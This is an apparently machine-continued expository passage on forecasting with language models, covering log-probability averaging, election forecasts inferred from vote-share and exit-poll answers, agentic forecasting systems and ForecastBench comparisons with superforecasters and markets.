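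Rare events remain a problem when the forecast is a weighted average of the percentages a model might give. If the model puts 97% of its probability on "1" and 3% on "50", the average is 2.5%, more than double its usual answer of 1%. Even a small probability on large numbers keeps the average from getting very low. Odds computed from the likelihoods of headlines have no such floor, although small errors in wording can distort them just as badly.

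The system scored 0.186 on 72 test forecasts, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o and 0.25 for always answering 50%. It also searched for news and trends, extracted the main events from headlines, and corrected its probabilities with a fitted curve. The experiment didn't test a version that kept these steps but dropped the weighting, so it doesn't show how much the log-probabilities contributed.

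The fitted curve alone could affect the score a great deal. If a quarter of the events in such a test happen, a forecaster who has learned only that and gives every event 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. The system also wrote the events it forecast, so its score may not carry over to questions that people choose.

The same averaging would work on any base model whose token probabilities are available. However, the average would use the percentages these models generate, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated.

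### Inferring an election forecast from other answers

A forecaster can also ask a model about something related to the event and calculate the forecast from the answer. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, did this for the US presidential election. They asked a model what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state, told it to answer with a single whole number, and read the model's probability for each number from 0 to 100.

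Each candidate then has a distribution of possible vote shares, and a candidate's chance of winning a state is the chance that their share exceeds the other's. For example, suppose Smith is equally likely to get 49% or 51%, and Jones is equally likely to get 48% or 50%. Smith wins in three of the four combinations, which gives a 75% chance. The calculation treats the two shares as independent, so those three include an impossible result, in which Smith gets 51% and Jones gets 50% of the same vote.

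For 2020, the model's predicted shares were within half a percentage point of the actual shares on average, but the 2020 result was in its training data. For 2024, it gave Kamala Harris a 95% chance of winning and predicted that she would beat Donald Trump by 303 electoral votes to 235, but Trump won by 312 to 226.

One wrong forecast doesn't refute a method. In this case, the states that Joe Biden won in 2020 were worth exactly 303 electoral votes in 2024, so the model may simply have repeated the previous map, much as Dhingra and colleagues' models repeated outdated facts.

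The 95% also depends on treating the states as independent. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance in each of five equal states and needs three of them. The chance of winning overall is 84% if the states are independent, but 70% if they all swing together. Polling errors and late news usually affect many states at once, so the independent calculation overstates the favorite's chance of winning. Combining headline odds for separate states would have the same problem.

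Bradshaw and colleagues also tried the method on four sizes of Llama 3.2. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, gave nearly the same forecast for Alabama and California. The 11-billion-parameter version favored the correct party in each state, but the two candidates' shares often added up to well under 100%. Only the largest, with 90 billion parameters, produced consistent shares. Checking whether related answers are consistent is an easy way to find out that a model is too weak for the task.

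In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used a less direct method because many models refused to predict the winner. They asked each model how voters overall would answer exit-poll questions, then how Harris, Trump and Biden voters would each answer them. If everyone votes for one of these candidates, the answer for all voters must be an average of the groups' answers, with the vote shares as weights.

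Suppose there are only two candidates, and a model predicts that 40% of Harris voters and 80% of Trump voters expect life to get worse for the next generation. If it predicts 66% for all voters, these predictions imply that Harris gets 35% of the vote, because 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 80 = 66.

When the groups give similar answers, rounding a single answer can change the predicted winner. If the figures are 50% for Harris voters and 55% for Trump voters, an overall figure of 52% gives Harris 60% of the vote, while 53% gives her 40%.

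The winner implied by GPT-4o's answers changed with the question. Questions about how well the federal government was working pointed to Trump, while questions about education, immigration and climate change pointed to Harris. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, a summary of the study, adds taxes and inflation to the topics that favored Trump. For some questions, no set of vote shares could fit GPT-4o's answers. For example, its estimate of the share of all voters who expected life to get better was lower than its estimate for any of the three groups, which is impossible because the overall share must be an average of the groups' shares.

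Even a consistent answer would be a vote share rather than a chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote may be almost certain to win, or may lose under the US electoral college.

Inferring the outcome from news text in a similar way might reduce reporting bias. A forecaster could choose a dateline several months after an election and compare the likelihoods of "President Smith" and "President Jones" in a routine story about a speech, since newspapers print such stories whoever has won. A candidate's fame could still skew the comparison, as Obama's may have done in Duderstadt and Helm's test.

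### Asking a model that can search and reason

The strongest alternative is a system that looks up current information, reasons about it and states a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one, built by the company FutureSearch, estimating the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, citing the number of viruses involved and the difficulty of measuring a decline.

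The usual test of such systems is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates others from databases, such as those of economic statistics. It compares the systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In the autumn of 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters first, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081.

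By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system splits each question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, where people had kept their lead longest.

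*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a more exact figure for its own system, a difficulty-adjusted score of 71.0 on 400 past ForecastBench questions, against 70.9 for the superforecaster median. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible. The formula 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score, fits all three points and would make 71.0 equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.084.

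The comparison with people has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its own statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

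Good Judgment also asks how much of the accuracy comes from copying market prices. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market prices as a starting point. In September 2025, superforecasters held at 100% for a cut that did happen, while the AI's forecast at one point fell below 90%. A base model that scores headlines without market prices in its prompt would at least give an independent estimate, which could be useful even if it were less accurate.

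Copying the market price is a good strategy on such questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, shows that the benchmark measures the difficulty of each market question by the squared error of the market price. An adjusted score of zero therefore means matching the market. Superforecasters averaged −0.0173, slightly better than the market, but on only 57 questions.

Tournament results are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarters up to mid-2025, although one of the four differences could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan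 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems, compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI equals human forecasters.

### What a headline forecast would have to beat

Matching superforecasters is a demanding standard for a base model with an old cutoff and no search. A lower standard, though still a hard one, is to beat a forecast made without a language model, such as the market price or the historical frequency of the event. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared its system with others, including Cassi's and one based on Grok 4.20, in the 400-question test and found that only its own beat such a forecast by a statistically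 significant margin.

The fairest comparison would give both methods the same information. Lu supplied each model with about 30 short news summaries per question, and a forecaster could put the same summaries above a pair of headlines. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.207 when asked directly. A base model of similar size, used to compare the likelihoods of headlines under those summaries, would have to score below 0.207 to justify the extra work and below 0.135 to beat o3.

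Lu's paper greatly overstates human experts' lead over o3 because it compares the experts' median score with o3's average. It sets the experts' median of 0.0225 across questions against o3's average of 0.135 and concludes that the experts are far ahead. A few bad misses raise an average much more than a median, and the experts' average was 0.157, on a subset of 157 questions.

Headline scoring might compare better with other methods on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the risk of a recession. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still expect them to trail the best superforecasters. With a base model, the forecaster could put a report of the new government above both headlines,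 then replace it with a report of the old government's re-election and compare the odds. A constant bias in wording or reporting would cancel out in the comparison, but nobody appears to have tried this.
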